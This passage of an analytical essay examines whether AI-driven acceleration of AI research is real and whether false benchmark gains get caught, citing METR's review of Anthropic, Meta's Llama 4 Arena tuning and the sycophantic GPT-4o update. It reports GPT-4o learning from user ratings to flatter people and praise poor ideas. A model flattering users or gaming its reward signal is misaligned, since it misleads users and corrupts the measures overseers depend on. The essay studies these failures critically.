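The results are also strong evidence against Reed's claim that a model must have seen a task done before it can do it. Reed could reply that mathematics resembles code, since the written proof is the work itself and there were plenty of other proofs to learn from. The results barely affect his claim about evaluation, because a machine can check a proof, which gives a loop that searches for proofs a measure that is very hard to fake (provided someone confirms that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant). No program can check a company's strategy or a peace proposal that way. Theoretical physics lies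 somewhere between, since people can check a derivation on paper but need observation to learn whether it describes nature correctly.

### How much contact with the world is enough

Reed anticipates the reply that future models will learn from far fewer examples. He answers that better algorithms have a weak record of achieving this, and that improvements in what models achieve with a given amount of computing seem to come largely from better data. His main answer is that learning more efficiently doesn't help when there are no relevant data to learn from.

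Reed's second answer is right that some contact with the world is necessary, but it doesn't show that the contact must be laborious. Suppose a model today would need 10,000 real negotiations to learn to negotiate well. A model that learned a hundred times more efficiently would need 100, which one company could arrange. How laborious the contact must be depends on how quickly learning efficiency improves, and Reed's evidence for that is a record of past progress, which agents doing AI research might beat.

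A related reply is that a model could be deployed without the skills it needs and learn them on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could develop the necessary learning method, because it would lack a realistic range of problems on which to compare methods. This seems too strong, since a laboratory could measure how quickly each method learns unfamiliar games, programming languages and branches of mathematics. The research agent that Weco's system produced did well at weather forecasting, a kind of task not used in its development. Improvements in method can therefore carry over to some extent, though nobody has shown that they would carry over to running a restaurant.

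Reed's argument about time is stronger. If a business deal takes three months to succeed or fail, 10,000 copies of a model could produce 40,000 outcomes in a year, but there would be time for only about four rounds of changing the approach and checking whether the change worked. Running more copies would not shorten the three months, so a research loop that normally gets its score in five minutes would have to wait.

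The simplest reply is that laboratories aren't isolated, because they sell their models. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 available to paying customers on the day it announced the model. Reed agrees, and expects wider abilities to arrive this way. He also grants in his footnotes that a laboratory can use its own models for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work, and that it could build factories or hire people to record themselves working. His argument therefore applies fully only to an isolated laboratory, which no one is running. For real laboratories, it implies that progress outside coding will keep to the pace of deployment, which is plausible but much less dramatic than his title.

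AI research is the most important case in which a laboratory is its own customer. If a new model helps researchers build the next one, the laboratory sees the benefit directly, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this is happening. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the benefit is harder to measure than to detect, even when a laboratory can watch its own staff at work. The estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations.

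To judge gains in work outside the company, an AI company depends on what customers report. Franzen relays an account from Joe Haddad, an engineer at the software company Vercel, who said his team used Fable 5.2 to finish in a few days projects it had already spent weeks on. That may well be accurate, but Anthropic chose the testimonial, and the developers in the 2025 trial were also confident that AI had saved them time. User ratings and revenue can mislead too. A record of what the model did and how the work turned out would be better evidence, but it usually belongs to the customer, who may not want to share it. Reed thinks organisations with such records have far more bargaining power than they realise, and says Ukraine has begun to use the power it has from its experience of drone warfare.

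## Judging whether false gains are corrected

Slow checks would matter less if false gains corrected themselves. People who expect this usually point to one of two mechanisms. The first is that a model that only seems better is no better at research, so its false gain can't speed up the next round. The second is that users may be disappointed with the model, or a competitor may test it and publish the result.

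### Why a useless gain can survive

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the process by which AI improves AI into steps. A higher score on a capability index should bring more research labour, because better models do more of the work. More labour increases total research effort, which raises the score. With a false gain, the first step fails because the score rises without bringing more labour.

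That makes the false gain self-limiting, but no step in the chain removes it from the recipe. The laboratory also still believes the inflated score when it plans its next training run or judges whether its models have become dangerous.

A laboratory might notice that its research has sped up less than it expected. Suppose a round of research takes ten days at first and gets faster in proportion to the model's capability. If the laboratory believes its model is 1.61 times as capable as the original, it will expect a round to take 6.2 days. If the true figure is 1.34, a round will take 7.5 days. But research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the staff could attribute the delay to that rather than to an overestimate of the model's capability. They would have to test the model separately to find the actual cause, as Weco's researchers did when they checked whether their improved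 agent was any better at improving agents.

A false gain can be corrected after users or competitors expose it, or after an independent check inside the laboratory finds it. In both cases, someone who controls the training recipe has to act on the finding.

### How precise a check has to be

Suppose an automated research loop reports a 10% gain in every round, and 4 of those 10 points are false. After five rounds it reports

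1.10⁵ = 1.61

times the starting capability, but the model really has

1.06⁵ = 1.34

times. The report is 20% too high, and after ten rounds it would be 45% too high.

To reveal this, the laboratory needs a test that doesn't share the weaknesses of the loop's own benchmark, and the test's random error has to be small compared with the gap. On a logarithmic scale, the gap grows in each round by

ln(1.10) − ln(1.06) = 0.037

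or about 3.7%. If the independent comparison with the starting model has a standard error of s, the gap reaches two standard errors after 2s/0.037 rounds. A laboratory that sounds the alarm at two standard errors would still miss the problem half the time at that point, because luck can hide it. Catching it four times in five takes about 2.8s/0.037 rounds.

| Standard error of the check | Fresh tasks for each model | Rounds until the gap is two standard errors | Rounds until the check catches it four times in five |
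|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 800 | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 200 | 6 | 8 |
| 20% | 50 | 11 | 16 |

The task numbers assume that capability means the number of tasks solved, and that each model solves roughly half. Somewhat fewer tasks would be needed if both models were given the same ones. A check on 800 tasks would probably expose the false gain by the fifth round, while a check on 200 would have about an even chance of finding it. With 50 tasks, the laboratory would have to wait until round 16, when reported capability would be 4.6 times the starting level and actual capability 2.5 times. Sixteen rounds might take two weeks if each is a night of small experiments, but years if each includes a large training run.

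Tests of long tasks are often much less precise than this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly saturated the benchmark, which contained few very long tasks, and that the human times for many of those were guessed rather than measured. The example measures capability in a different unit from hours of human work, but an estimate whose upper limit is about twelve times its lower limit is too imprecise to settle a dispute about 20%.

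A check can also share part of the loop's fault. If half of the false gain also appears on the independent test, that test will show 8% growth per round. With a 5% standard error, the gap then takes six rounds instead of three to reach two standard errors. The laboratory would also correct its five-round figure only to 1.47, and could easily believe it had found the whole problem.

### The Llama 4 that people couldn't download

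Two cases from April 2025 show how false gains came to light. On April 5 Meta released two Llama 4 models and advertised that the larger one, Maverick, ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. The announcement mentioned the tuning only in small print.

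Within about a day, researchers noticed that the version on the website wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the downloadable one didn't. LMArena, which ran the site, said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, published more than 2,000 of the contests, and changed its rules. It also put the downloadable version up for voting, and by April 11 it ranked 32nd.

The main correction took less than a week, partly because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the tuned version on LMArena, and the difference was visible in almost every answer. LMArena also had a reputation to protect. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own service and served the tuned version to everyone, there would have been no discrepancy to notice, although the high rank might still have been weak evidence of the model's ability in mathematics or programming.

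Another part of the problem took longer to emerge. At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena leading up to the release. If 27 equally good variants differ only by luck, the best will score about two standard deviations above the average. The variants surely differed in quality too, so nobody can say how much of the score was luck. In January 2026, nine months after the release, Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

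The votes probably did reflect visitors' preference for the tuned version's answers. People were wrong to treat that preference as a measure of the released model and of capability in general.

### The flattering GPT-4o

Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It praised poor ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

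OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the model learned to agree with users.

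Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small share of users who got the new model in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users posted examples over the weekend, and on Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was complete roughly four days after the rollout ended.

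The correction was quick, but the episode counts against treating real use as the final test. The ratings and the live trial both came from real users, and both favoured the faulty update. A loop that kept whatever raised those measures would have kept the update and then searched for more changes like it. The correction came from people who read whole conversations and objected to them, and the expert testers could have made the same judgement before the release.

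Both reactions could have come from the same people. Someone rating a single answer may enjoy the praise but find it tiresome or alarming after a few days. OpenAI said in its first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A laboratory could measure longer-term reactions, but then each result would take weeks.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later confirmed in an experiment that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 1,604 participants discussed or read about personal conflicts. Those who got flattering answers rated them as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

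After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would block a release over behaviour problems even when other tests looked good, and would give more weight to testers who talk to the model. It also added tests for flattery. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI restored access to the older model within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

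An automated loop can test for flattery, so this fault should now be easier to catch. But OpenAI added that test to its release process after the fault had reached the public. Ratings will probably be just as misleading about the next fault that people find pleasant, if nobody has written a test for it.

### What revenue can detect

Revenue, the outermost check in the robustness argument, should be harder to inflate than ratings, since people have to pay. Customers will stop paying for a model that can't do their work if they can tell it is failing and have a better one to switch to. But a flattering model easily keeps its paying customers, because they want to come back.

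Even an accurate revenue figure is hard to interpret as a measure of progress. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and that their combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

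Growth this fast would also hide small false gains. Tenfold growth in a year is about 21% a month. If a laboratory's models were improving 6% per round instead of the reported 10%, no one could detect the difference in sales that were rising that quickly for many other reasons. Revenue is more likely to reveal that a model fails badly at what customers bought it for.

### Whether Anthropic is really speeding up

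False gains matter most when people use scores to judge a whole laboratory. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) makes the considerably larger claim that the company is developing AI twice as quickly as a year ago, without mentioning "well-specified tasks".

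The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A trick that works on only one benchmark would barely change the index, but a flaw shared by most of its benchmarks could change it noticeably.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such benchmarks contain problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong, and that developers now train models with reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem. Better scores therefore needn't mean that models have improved at the other things research requires. Salvaggio doesn't regard the gains as fake, and AI research constantly uses programming, which is among the skills a program can check.

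However, inflation produces a false acceleration only if the false share of the gains grows. If two fifths of every gain had always been false, the real gains would have doubled along with the reported ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If real progress had stayed at 12 points a year, gains specific to the tests would have had to rise from 3 points a year to 17. That is possible, since the training methods changed, but it would be a very large shift. Models also solved open mathematical problems in October, which makes it hard to believe that most of the recent progress is false.

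Analysts also disagree about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that scores for public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. The higher estimate depends partly on unreleased models, which outsiders can't retest.

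The acceleration might also be real but caused by something other than AI doing the research. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it attributes most of the present acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

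Small errors in the measured speed-up have large effects on what follows from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, with more computing being another. Doubling overall progress through better methods alone would therefore require methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour:

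speed-up in methods = √(increase in labour)

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast, which needs 4 to 9 times as much labour, and guesses that the labour multiple needed today is about 10 because the easier ideas have already been found. If the overall speed-up were 1.4, which is METR's figure when it includes other companies' models, only about three times as much labour would be needed by the same reasoning.

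Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to this estimate. The match only weakly supports the estimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, its framing, and people's inaccurate answers to such questions. Cotra also stresses that the labour estimate is very uncertain.

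METR saw evidence that might distinguish real acceleration from better test scores. Anthropic gave it data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing, and it also saw estimates of algorithmic progress, which usually means how much less computing a given result now requires. An independent team could remeasure such savings to check, without relying on the newest benchmarks, whether the methods had improved. But Anthropic redacted those estimates, along with other evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

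An outside review corrected one of Anthropic's own statements, which had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The public waited about three months for this correction, which was possible only because Anthropic had shown METR the private version. In an amended securities filing of November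 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

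The slope of the index doesn't prove whether progress is steady or accelerating. When models already solve most of a benchmark's tasks, a large improvement can raise the score by only a few points, which would hide real acceleration. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated too. The figure for code changes measures how much of the work AI does alone. A laboratory could speed up greatly while people still contributed to most changes, or it could automate nearly all of them and still be limited by experiments.

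About seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next models. His statement needn't contradict the October report, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress that continues at the usual rate, especially if each advance is getting harder. Faster releases don't prove that progress has sped up, since a company can release more often by making each improvement smaller.

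The two companies use different indices, so their trends can't be compared directly. An outside group could test both companies' old and new models on the same new set of tasks, kept secret from the people who train the models and hard enough that the newest models fail many of them. If Anthropic's lead in speed disappeared on this test, its index had probably exaggerated the acceleration or DeepMind's had missed some. The test would cover only work that the group knew how to grade.

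### The errors most likely to last

An error that every evaluator shares tends to go uncorrected, because other evaluations repeat it. If all benchmarks leave out messy work, they will all overrate a model that handles only tidy tasks. Competitors may not expose the error, since a company whose models have the same weakness gains little by doing so. Llama 4's inflated rank, which gave one company an advantage over the others, lasted days, whereas SWE-bench Verified, whose faults affected everyone's scores, remained a standard test for about a year and a half.

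Errors that please customers can last because customers don't want to complain about them. The flattering version of GPT-4o was crude enough that users mocked it. A milder version that agreed with people slightly too often might have raised ratings, kept subscribers and never caused a scandal. To detect the problem, someone would have to know the right answers and compare them with the model's.

Rare errors escape correction because they are hard to detect in tests and hard for users to trace. Suppose that a new training recipe makes a model give dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss this 90% of the time, and it would take about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. At 100 million conversations a day, the model would give such advice 10,000 times daily, but each case would reach a different user, who couldn't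 tell a new fault in the recipe from an ordinary mistake.

Errors are also harder to correct when their effects appear late. If an AI-written program becomes hard to maintain only after a year, the company that sold the model will have replaced the model several times by then. Customers may blame their own programmers, and the company may still be using the change to its training recipe that caused the problem.
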